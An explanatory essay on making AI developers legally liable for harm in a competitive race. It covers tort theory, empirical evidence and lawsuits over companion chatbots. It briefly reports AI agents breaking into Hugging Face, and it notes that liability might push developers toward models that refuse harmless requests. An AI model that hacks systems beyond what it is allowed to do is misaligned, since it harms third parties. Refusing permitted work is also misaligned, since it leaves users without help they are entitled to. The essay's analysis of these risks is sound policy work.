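# Legal liability as a safeguard in a competitive AI race

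## What the proposal is and the law it relies on

Someone who is legally liable for harm must compensate the victim, obey a court order or accept punishment. One proposal would make this liability the main safeguard in the competition to build advanced AI. Governments would let developers, the firms that train AI models and release or run them, keep competing without needing a licence. Whoever caused harm would have to pay for it or face punishment, and legislators and courts would adjust the rules as new kinds of harm appeared.

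People who worry about AI catastrophes have mostly asked for bans or safety regulation. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast episode, presented lawsuits as another approach. The idea has since gained support in the US Senate. Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing on 30 September 2026 that the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" should apply to AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill to let victims sue. Durbin told the companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly", according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

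### Why a race leaves strangers with the risk

An AI race is competition in which the rewards for being first are large enough to tempt rivals to trade safety for speed. The market for general-purpose AI is prone to such races, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), because it has high fixed costs, low marginal costs and network effects. A model costs a great deal to train but little to serve to one more customer, so an early lead is valuable.

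The leader keeps most of that gain, but much of the risk falls on other people. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning the firm that causes it does not factor it into its decision.

Suppose a developer can release its next model a month early by skipping a safety test, and the extra month is worth $100 million. Skipping the test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $300 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $300 million. The developer would bear a tenth of the damage, through lost business and a fallen share price, and strangers would bear the other $270 billion. The developer weighs a gain of $100 million against its own expected loss of $30 million, and skips the test. Without rivals, the month might be worth only $20 million, and the developer would run the test out of self-interest. If the law made it pay for all the damage, it would run the test even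 when racing rivals, because its expected loss would be $300 million.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calls one part of this problem the "hazard externality": each developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the paper's model of three competing developers, each counts a third of that danger. An agreement among the three would make them count all of the danger to one another, but they would still ignore the losses of people outside the industry.

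Outsiders have no contract they can use to demand more care. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that the incident was a main subject of the September hearing. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran those agents. A victim in that position could make a claim through a lawsuit that it could not make through the market.

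### The legal tools

Most claims of this kind belong to tort law, the part of civil law that lets victims sue for wrongs that need not involve a contract. The ordinary tort claim is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The victim must prove both the failure and that it led to the injury. Courts usually examine how the defendant carried out an activity, not whether the defendant should have engaged in it at all. *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil's case for liability, gives the example of a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. A developer that ran all the standard tests would therefore probably escape liability if a criminal later bypassed the model's safeguards and used it for a massive scam.

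Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careful. US courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry large risks to others even when people take care. For example, people who blast rock with dynamite or keep tigers are liable for the injuries that result. There is disagreement about whether training a frontier model belongs in this class. The law professor Ryan Calo, in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts are unlikely to include it under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

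Legislators could settle the matter by statute. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability on developers of the most powerful models, but only for catastrophes. It sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims of smaller harms would still rely on negligence and product liability law.

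Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. It focuses more on the product than on the maker's conduct. In some jurisdictions, a design is defective only if the maker could have used a safer one at a feasible cost, according to *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Applying product liability to AI first requires deciding whether software is a product. The Hawley–Durbin bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. In the European Union, a directive that applies from December 2026 makes it easier to seek compensation for defective commercial AI software.

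A claimant who wins usually receives compensatory damages, which is money meant to cover the loss. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. US courts have traditionally awarded these only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove.

A court can issue an injunction as well as award money. An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop doing it, and it can come before the damage is complete. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's attorney general ask for both money and an order against further use of a dangerous model, as The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* explains.

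Public authorities can also impose regulatory fines and criminal penalties. A regulatory fine punishes the breach of a rule, whether or not there is a victim, and the money goes to public funds. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators can fine companies that fail to label certain AI-generated content. Criminal penalties include prison and require a higher standard of proof. In October 2026, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would extend criminal penalties to hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

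State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for breaches of its obligations to other states, which includes stopping the breach and making good the injury. A claim depends on attribution, a finding that the act counts as the state's own. A private hacker's crime does not become a government's breach merely because the hacker lives in that country.

### How legal deterrence differs from other restraints

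Legal deterrence works because everyone knows beforehand that a penalty follows harm. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that tort law compensates the injured and also prevents harm, because the threat of future sanctions gives companies a reason to avoid injuring anyone.

Rules such as compulsory tests, audits or licences apply before any harm occurs, so a developer that skips a compulsory test has broken the law even if its model never hurts anyone. Under liability alone, the developer may skip the test but bears the financial consequences if an accident follows. It can find cheaper or better precautions than a regulator would have prescribed, but it can also risk taking too few. The two approaches can overlap, since a court may treat breaking a safety rule as evidence of negligence.

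Voluntary commitments do not carry the penalty that legal liability would. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. Earlier voluntary commitments also give some reason for caution, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found companies had kept them unevenly.

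Legal deterrence is different from military deterrence, in which one state threatens another with force, sabotage or retaliation, perhaps to stop it from building a dangerous system. A military threat is credible if the state can carry it out, while a legal threat is credible if a court has power over the defendant or its property and someone can prove a case there.

### Firms, groups and states

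The proposal is best suited to firms, because they can be identified, located and made to pay damages. These firms include developers, cloud providers and deployers, which are businesses that use someone else's model. In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations ranging from wrongful death to public nuisance. More than a dozen state attorneys general had also asked the company to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident.

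Criminal and terrorist groups hide their members and assets, so a damages award against them is often worth little. States have the money to pay damages, but sovereign immunity generally shields them from suits. Weil argues that even when a government waives immunity, its officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones.

| Tool | Firms | Criminal groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
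| Damages in negligence, strict or product liability | Yes, up to what the firm can pay | In principle; victims seldom find the members or the money | Seldom, because of sovereign immunity |
| Injunction | Yes | Only where a court can reach members or equipment | Seldom against a foreign state |
| Regulatory fine | Yes | Hardly ever | Not against a foreign state |
| Criminal penalty | Yes, for firms and sometimes executives | Yes, if police can identify and arrest members | Not the state itself; sometimes its agents |
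| State responsibility | No | No, unless the group's act counts as a state's | Yes |

The law can also put pressure on groups and states indirectly, through the firms whose models they use or steal. Weil thinks a developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, could plausibly be liable when someone does harm with a modified copy. The developer would then have a reason to make misuse harder, even if nobody catches the culprit. a16z would limit this liability by having courts presume that the user is liable for what a model produces at the user's request, unless the developer was clearly at fault. If the user is an anonymous gang abroad, that presumption would often leave the victim with nobody to sue.

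### The argument in six premises

Expected liability is the chance of harm, times the chance of being held liable for it, times the sum actually paid. In the earlier example, the chance of harm was one in a thousand and strangers stood to lose $270 billion. If the victims have an even chance of winning in court and the developer can pay in full, expected liability is $135 million, enough to make the developer run the test. If it can pay no more than $100 billion, expected liability drops to $50 million. Adding the $30 million it already expected to lose brings the total to $80 million, which is less than the $100 million the month is worth, so the developer skips the test. The proposal therefore depends on several conditions holding at once, including that victims are likely enough to win and that the developer can pay enough of what it owes.

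1. *Expected liability raises care.* Hawley told the hearing that he would "go out on a limb" and predict that developers facing liability would pay more attention to how they train their models. That is a forecast. If managers discount distant lawsuits, or misjudge the danger, damages compensate victims and prevent little.

2. *It still does so in a race.* A firm that sees defeat as ruin may accept the risk of a ruinous judgment, a possibility that the race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) allows for. Governments would then need some limit that binds all the competitors at once.

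3. *Victims can prove blame.* The Future of Life Institute calls proof of negligence or defect an impossible burden, because the evidence sits inside the developers' labs. The law professor Anat Lior is less pessimistic: she told Axios that a court can infer fault from the circumstances when a driverless car runs a red light. Where proof does fail, the careless developer pays the same as the careful one, which is nothing. Strict liability only partly solves this, since the victim must still trace the harm to the model.

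4. *Defendants can pay.* An accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, Weil observes, and past that point the firm has no financial reason to care how much worse things get. Liability might then work tolerably well for scams and outages, and fail for the disasters that most worry its supporters.

5. *The law adapts fast enough.* a16z regards existing law as flexible and already adapting to AI. An article in Lawfare is more doubtful: it lists regulation's slow pace among three causes of underinvestment in safety, beside race dynamics and firms' inability to pay. Delay creates a period in which a new kind of harm costs its author nothing, and the fastest developer profits most from it. Legislators in Washington are still at the drafting stage. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October on the CLAIM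 Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Democrats were preparing further liability legislation after winning both chambers of Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

6. *It reaches foreigners, criminals and states.* A judgment is hard to enforce against a developer with few assets in the country where the injury happened. If the law binds only firms at home, it may hand the lead to competitors who take less care, or persuade developers to move.

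Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes building policy around liability and using other instruments to fill the gaps. It responds to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who give liability a subsidiary role, mostly to fill gaps until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Those who put speed first, including a16z, would protect developers from much of this liability by capping damages and setting time limits on claims, so that fear of lawsuits does not keep startups out of the market.

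## How the prospect of paying damages changes a firm's care

The idea that expected liability makes firms more careful comes from the economic analysis of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, which implies that some accidents are not worth preventing. Economists later put the argument into mathematical form, and the best-known version is by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School.

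### How a firm chooses its level of care

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts with an injurer who spends x on care. An accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x). More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum.

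An injurer that never pays damages bears only the cost of its own care, x, so it has no financial reason to spend anything on care. If it must pay for the harm, h, after every accident, its expected cost becomes x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. This is also the total expected cost to society, so the injurer minimises its own cost by choosing the socially optimal level of care, x*.

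Suppose a developer runs an AI service that has a 3% chance each year of doing $1 billion of harm to strangers. A $10 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1%. Adding a second safeguard for another $15 million would cut it to 0.5%.

| Safeguards | Cost of care | Yearly chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3% | $30 million | $30 million |
| First only | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $20 million |
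| Both | $25 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $30 million |

A developer that pays for all the harm buys the first safeguard, which costs $10 million and saves $20 million. It declines the second, which would cost $15 million and save $5 million. In this model, the remaining 1% risk is the right amount. Anyone who thinks a company may not expose strangers to such a danger, whatever it costs to prevent, will disagree, because the model weighs lives against money.

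US judges reasoned in a similar way before the economists did. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. If the precaution would reduce the danger without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. For the developer's first safeguard, B is $10 million and P times L is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, so leaving it out is negligent. For the second, B is $15 million and P times L is only $5 million, so a court applying the formula would not require it.

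### Where negligence and strict liability differ

Under strict liability the developer pays for every accident, so its costs are those in the last column of the table. Under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose the court requires the first safeguard. Without it, the developer expects to lose $30 million. With it, the developer loses only the $10 million the safeguard costs, because a careful developer owes no damages. Buying both safeguards would cost $25 million, so the developer again buys only the first. Shavell credits the economist John Brown with first proving, in 1973, that the two rules produce the same care.

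Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of risky activity. Suppose an AI service earns $15 million a year before the cost of safeguards and accidents. Under strict liability, the developer expects to spend $10 million on safeguards and $10 million on damages, so it shuts the service down or never launches it. Under negligence, it spends $10 million on safeguards, owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and makes a $5 million profit. Strangers bear the $10 million of expected harm, so society is $5 million worse off than if the service did not exist.

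More generally, let b(z) be the benefit of carrying out an activity z times. A strictly liable injurer continues until the benefit of one more round equals x*, the cost of care, plus p(x*)h, the harm still expected despite that care. Under negligence, the injurer continues until that benefit equals x* alone, so it does too much, and the excess grows with p(x*)h. For an AI developer, z might be the number of models it releases or the number of agents it runs at once, so under negligence it could test every release properly and still release too many.

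Shavell notes that courts could in principle rule on the level of activity, but they would have to determine both how much was appropriate and how much took place. The same difficulty affects any precaution that a court cannot easily observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. In an AI company, it might be how attentively engineers read the logs of a safety test. A court applying a negligence rule would probably check only that the test took place, while a strictly liable company has a reason to read the logs carefully. Shavell (2024) treats this as a main advantage of strict liability. He also found that only the United States reserves strict liability for uncommon activities, so a dangerous activity is no longer subject to it there once the activity becomes common enough. That could matter more for AI agents, which are already widely used, than for training the largest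 models, which few companies attempt.

Victims can often take precautions too. A company that connects an AI agent to its payment system can limit what the agent may spend, perhaps more cheaply than the developer can make the agent reliable. Calabresi called the party with the cheaper precaution the "least-cost avoider". If the developer compensates every loss in full, the company has no reason to set a limit. The usual remedy is to deny or reduce compensation for careless victims, which gives them a reason to take care but doesn't stop them from exposing themselves to the risk too often. Shavell shows that no liability rule based on care alone gives both sides the right level of care and activity.

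Liability also does more for strangers, such as the owner of a website that someone else's AI agent attacks, than for customers. If buyers could see how risky each firm's product was, they would pay less for dangerous ones, and firms would take proper care even without lawsuits. If buyers cannot tell one firm's product from another's, no firm can charge more for safety, and none provides it unless the law makes firms pay for harm. If buyers also underestimate the average danger, strict liability keeps them from buying too much, because it adds the expected harm to the price. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child is probably in this last position.

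### When victims recover less than they lost

The calculations so far assume that the developer always pays. Suppose victims recover in only 40% of cases, because some never learn the cause of their loss and others cannot prove it. Under strict liability the $10 million safeguard then looks like this to the developer:

| | Expected payments without safeguard | Expected payments with safeguard | Saving | Does it buy? |
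|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims always recover | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Victims recover in 40% of cases | $12 million | $4 million | $8 million | No |
| The same, with damages multiplied by 2.5 | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |

The last row applies the remedy from A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998). If an injurer pays only some of the time, courts should multiply the harm by one over the chance of paying, here 1/0.4, or 2.5. The developer would pay $2.5 billion when it loses, of which $1 billion compensates the victims and $1.5 billion is punitive. Its average payment across the cases it wins and loses would then equal the $1 billion harm.

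Missed cases weaken negligence somewhat less. A developer without the safeguard expects to pay $12 million in damages, while one with it pays $10 million for the safeguard and no damages, so the developer still buys it. This advantage disappears if courts award damages only for accidents that the safeguard would have prevented. Those accidents account for $20 million of the $30 million in expected harm, so the developer would expect to pay 40% of $20 million, or $8 million, which is less than the safeguard's price.

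The multiplier is hard for a court to apply, because the court has to estimate how many similar cases never reached it. It also leads to results that many people find odd. Polinsky and Shavell thought it gave no reason to impose punitive damages on Exxon for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, since the spill and its source were obvious. By the same logic, the largest multipliers in AI cases would apply to harms that are hard to notice or trace, such as data leaks and scams, and a highly visible disaster with an obvious culprit would lead to no punitive damages. US constitutional law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would be lawful. If victims recovered in only 5% of cases, the formula would call for punitive damages of 19 times the compensatory damages.

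Many victims do not sue because suing would cost them more than they would recover. In Shavell's example, an accident does 100 of harm, the victim would have to spend 200 to sue, and the injurer could cut the chance of the accident from 100% to 1% by spending 1 on care. Because the victim will not sue, the injurer takes no care and the loss of 100 is certain. If the injurer expected victims to sue, it would spend the 1, and the total expected cost, including the occasional lawsuit, would fall to 4. An AI-assisted fraud that takes a few hundred dollars from each victim creates the same problem, unless victims can sue together or a public authority sues for them.

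Victims can also sue too often. A victim deciding whether to sue ignores the defendant's legal costs and the court's, and so may bring a case that does little to improve anyone's care. Shavell suspects this happens with car accidents, which account for about half of US tort litigation, because drivers already have good reason to avoid a crash that might hurt them.

A firm's own judgment matters as much as the court's. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the article that separated care from activity, assumed that injurers were neutral towards risk and that the legal system cost nothing to run. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that proofs like Shavell's usually assume perfect rationality and perfect information. He doubts that either describes frontier AI companies, whose founders he considers prone to optimism. (Trout works for a company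 that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the subject.) In the example, the safeguard lowers the chance of harm by two percentage points, and the developer buys it only if it believes the reduction is at least one point. A management team that underestimates the benefit by more than half will therefore leave the safeguard out, even if victims always win.

Delays in paying damages also weaken a company's incentive to take care. If a judgment comes ten years after the harm and the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, it treats each dollar of damages as about 39 cents today. That is almost the same as if damages were paid immediately but victims won only 40% of the time. Courts can offset the discount by adding interest, but a manager who expects to leave within three years may still ignore the judgment.

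### Evidence from hospitals

Tort scholars have long asked whether real defendants behave as the model predicts. A reviewer at Jotwell, an online journal about legal research, called the results of four decades of work "maddeningly inconclusive". The effect of liability is hard to isolate, partly because governments seldom change liability law without changing other things at the same time.

Medical malpractice offers some of the better natural experiments, because US states have changed their rules at different times. Several capped noneconomic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering and other nonfinancial losses. If the threat of damages keeps hospitals careful, a cap should make them less safe. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps were associated with more preventable adverse events in hospitals.

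According to the abstract of an earlier version, which Public Citizen posted on its consumer law blog, Zabinski and Black compared the change in patient safety in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with the change in control states. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed hospitals everywhere, such as better drugs, provided that both groups would have followed the same trend without the caps. They measured safety with the Patient Safety Indicators, a federal health agency's measures of adverse events.

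This supports deterrence, even though the incentive is weak in this setting because most doctors carry insurance that pays the damages for them. That makes the evidence stronger, but it covers only five states, and the published result, as Zabinski and Black describe it, concerns certain non-fatal events rather than every kind of harm. In a 2015 draft, they also described earlier malpractice studies as having found weak and often null results.

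In one of the more cautious studies, Frakes and Jena were surprised by how little direct evidence there was that malpractice law improves doctors' work. Using hospital discharge records from 1977 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, they concluded that the damages then in force had at most a modest effect on the quality of treatment. They attributed this to courts judging doctors mostly by what other doctors customarily do, which protects a doctor who follows custom whether damages are large or small. Treatment seemed to respond more when states changed the standard itself, for example by judging doctors against national rather than local custom.

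If that explanation is right, a court that measured AI developers against the ordinary practice of their industry would give them little reason to do better than their rivals, however large the damages for carelessness. The Hand formula allows a court to find a whole industry's custom negligent, and Hand had already done so in a case about tugboats without radios (*The T.J. Hooper*, 1932), but a judge needs some evidence of what a better safeguard would cost and achieve.

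Liability can also encourage the wrong kind of care. Researchers have linked malpractice pressure to heavier use of diagnostic imaging. A scan may protect the doctor in court whether or not it helps the patient. An AI developer could likewise try to protect itself with long safety reports or with models that refuse harmless requests.

### Evidence from products

In 1994 the US Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most lawsuits against makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Because planes reached that age in different years, economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok could compare aircraft whose makers were still liable with aircraft whose makers no longer were. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) they estimated that ending the maker's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%.

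Helland and Tabarrok attribute this result to owners and pilots, who became more careful once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. They retired old planes, flew less at night, and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans. Accidents without a mechanical failure, which pilots can do most to prevent, fell noticeably. The result therefore fits the part of the theory that deals with victims' care, although at first sight it is the opposite of what the model predicts. It is weaker evidence about manufacturers, who remained liable for a plane's first 18 years and could hardly redesign planes they had sold in the 1970s. It also doesn't apply to a stranger whom an AI system harms without warning, since that person had no comparable precautions to take.

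Polinsky and Shavell, whose earlier work contributed much to the theory, became sceptical about using liability for ordinary products. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) argues that makers of widely sold goods already have strong reasons to make them safe, because customers abandon dangerous brands and regulators set standards. Lawsuits may therefore add little. The studies they reviewed, on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, gave no good evidence that liability had made the products safer. They weighed that uncertain benefit against legal and administrative costs of roughly a dollar for each dollar that reaches a plaintiff.

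Polinsky and Shavell's argument depends on informed customers and active regulators, and AI has less of both. A car buyer can look up crash ratings, and a regulator can order a recall. Few people can judge whether one language model is more likely than another to encourage a suicidal teenager, and in the United States a company needs no licence to train one. When the harm falls on outsiders, the customer's judgment is irrelevant. Trout draws a similar conclusion from the theoretical literature, that markets already discipline firms for small risks and for accidents that hurt their own customers, but do much less about catastrophes that hurt other people. Polinsky and Shavell's objection about legal costs, however, applies fully to AI, and cases that depend on the inner workings of a neural network may cost more than average.

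Suits over medical implants suggest that a firm with little to gain from a market may leave it rather than risk liability. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. DuPont and other large suppliers decided that the small market for implant materials was not worth the legal risk, and withdrew. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suits. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents for the polymers did not change significantly, presumably because suppliers had plenty of other customers.

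In the model, withdrawing from a market is a reduction in activity. Whether this reduction was good depends on what patients lost. Congress evidently thought they had lost too much, because in 1998 it exempted most material suppliers from such suits. A cloud provider or a volunteer who publishes a small AI model could withdraw for similar reasons, since either might earn very little from the product that causes the harm. A developer that expects to earn tens of billions of dollars from the product is less likely to withdraw.

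Galasso and Luo had earlier found an effect in the other direction. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they reported that medical-device patents declined in states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, most of all in fields where malpractice claims were common. Healthcare providers who fear being sued will pay for equipment that prevents lawsuits. By analogy, businesses liable for what their AI agents do would be more willing to buy monitoring software, and its developers would have more reason to improve it.

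### Evidence from individuals

*Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), by Jonathan Cardi, Randall Penfield and Albert Yoon, tested deterrence on people instead of institutions. More than 700 first-year law students read short scenarios involving risky behaviour and said how likely they would be to go ahead. Each student received at random one of four versions, which differed only in the legal consequences. The threat of a tort suit did not significantly change the students' answers, but the threat of criminal punishment had a large effect.

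Law students answering a questionnaire are in a very different position from a company deciding whether to release a model. They had no legal department to estimate the likely award and no board to answer to, and they reported only what they intended to do. Still, the study used random assignment, a strength that none of the studies of hospitals or products shares. Its result is a reason for caution about any version of the proposal that relies on damages to restrain individual users, or that assumes engineers will be careful because their employer might be sued.

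### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

No comparable study exists for AI companies, but a few recent cases can be followed closely. Character.AI runs an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Garcia alleged in her complaint that he had fallen in love with a chatbot, and that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the summary in the Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. Parents in other states brought similar suits.

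Character.AI tightened its rules in stages. On the day Garcia sued, it announced new protections, including a message directing users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. In December 2024, within days of a suit by two Texas families, it described a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers. In October 2025 it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, starting in late November. In 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the families' cases.

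The early changes are easier to credit to the lawsuits than the later ones, because they followed within hours or days, before California passed its law on companion chatbots. But a company cannot build a new model for teenagers in three days, so some of the work must have begun earlier. The lawsuits may have affected when the company announced the work more than whether it did it.

The ban on open-ended chat is harder to attribute to the lawsuits. By then the Federal Trade Commission had ordered Character.AI and several other companies to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children. California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots about two weeks before the company announced the ban, and one day before the announcement, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to keep minors off such products. The company's explanation mentioned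 news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits. A firm with dozens of pending claims has reasons not to mention them, so the omission is only weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't lead to the ban. Still, the order of events makes legislation at least as plausible a cause.

These causes are also hard to separate because one led to another. The Los Angeles Times reports that the high-profile lawsuits prompted California politicians to pass their chatbot bills. Garcia's complaint gave reporters a named child and pages of transcripts, and she later testified before the Senate. A lawsuit can therefore change an industry without any firm calculating its expected damages. If the lawsuits changed Character.AI mainly through press coverage and politics, that supports letting victims sue, but it gives less support to the claim that precisely calculated expected damages will produce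 the right amount of care.

Two other companies, OpenAI and Meta, provide a rough comparison. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI published a description of its safeguards and their weaknesses the same day, and introduced parental controls about a month later. Also in August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Senator Hawley opened an investigation, and Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. Press coverage and a senator's letter were enough to produce much the same kind of change at Meta in about two weeks.

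State officials add to the pressure. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT's users while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). Any safety measure OpenAI adopts now could be a response to the families, the states, the investors or its own staff.

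All of these changes were also fairly small sacrifices for the firms. By Character.AI's own account, minors made up a small share of its users, and parental controls do not slow the development of the next model. The accident model predicts that firms will adopt such safeguards first. It does not imply that a developer would adopt a safeguard that shortened its lead by several months, and none of these cases involved one. Character.AI has now filed for bankruptcy despite the limits.

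### What companies tell investors about lawsuits

Companies that sell shares to the US public must disclose the risks they face, and two large AI developers did so in 2026. Anthropic's filing, published on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. The filing from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devotes 38 of more than 250 pages to them (KSAT, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that people could sue it over harm done by its models and that it may not be able to insure itself adequately (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It adds that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

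Lawyers write these lists partly to protect the company. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) points out that disclosing a risk helps shield a company from later investor claims and does not mean that the company expects the event. The lists therefore show that executives know about the danger of lawsuits, but not that they run their laboratories differently because of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, thezvi complains that the filing plays down both the danger of the technology and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

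The filings also point to a loss that the model leaves out. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its filing from June 2026, the company warns that the start of a lawsuit could hurt its share price and investors' confidence, whatever the outcome, and that the novelty of its AI products may attract more litigation. If that is true, a company facing a possible suit stands to lose more than the expected damages. In the earlier example, where victims recovered in 40% of cases, the safeguard saved the developer only $8 million in expected damages. If each accident also led to publicity that cost the company $100 million in market value, the safeguard would save another $2 million. The total of $10 million would be just about enough for the developer to buy it.

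Only the defendant pays damages, however, while bad publicity can also hurt its rivals. KSAT quotes a warning by Anthropic that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Careful developers would then suffer for a careless one's accident, and the careless one would bear only part of the harm. A company can also be shut out of markets. SpaceX has disclosed that inquiries into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok could lead to lawsuits and the loss of access to some markets, and The Star quotes its admission that this has happened before.

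By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, in part because of complaints that Grok had created sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. US accounting rules require a company to record such a loss when it considers the loss probable and can estimate it, so the reserve is firmer evidence of expected liability than a list of risks. The sum also covers other disputes, and it doesn't measure what the company spends on prevention. The same filing names Grok's "Spicy" image mode as a possible source of lawsuits, and Gizmodo reported that users could still turn it on.

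## Whether liability still works when firms are racing

Shavell's basic accident model has one injurer and no competitors. When economists added competitors, they found that market structure hardly changed liability's effects for ordinary products. Trout traces this result to Shavell's work in the 1980s and quotes a review by the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, who conclude that governments can set competition policy without regard to the product liability rule.

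Suppose a gadget costs $10 to make and is expected to cause $5 of harm. A $2 safety feature would cut that harm to $1. A strictly liable maker expects to spend $15 per gadget without the feature and $13 with it, so it adds the feature. A monopolist that sells a million gadgets and a small firm that sells a thousand would make the same choice. Competition changes the price and the number of gadgets people buy, but not the cheapest way to make one. According to Trout, competition also does not reduce a liable firm's care in the simplest models of accidents that injure strangers.

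An AI developer differs from the gadget maker because much of its spending on safety is fixed. It pays for a piece of safety research once, however many customers it has. If research costing $60 million would reduce expected harm by $1 per user, a monopolist with 90 million users would save $90 million, so it would pay for the research. Three competitors with 30 million users each would save only $30 million apiece, so none would pay for it alone. If rivals can copy the results, a firm that does pay also helps its competitors.

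Care also takes time. The gadget maker's safety feature costs $2 no matter what other firms do, but a month of testing hurts a developer more when rivals are close behind.

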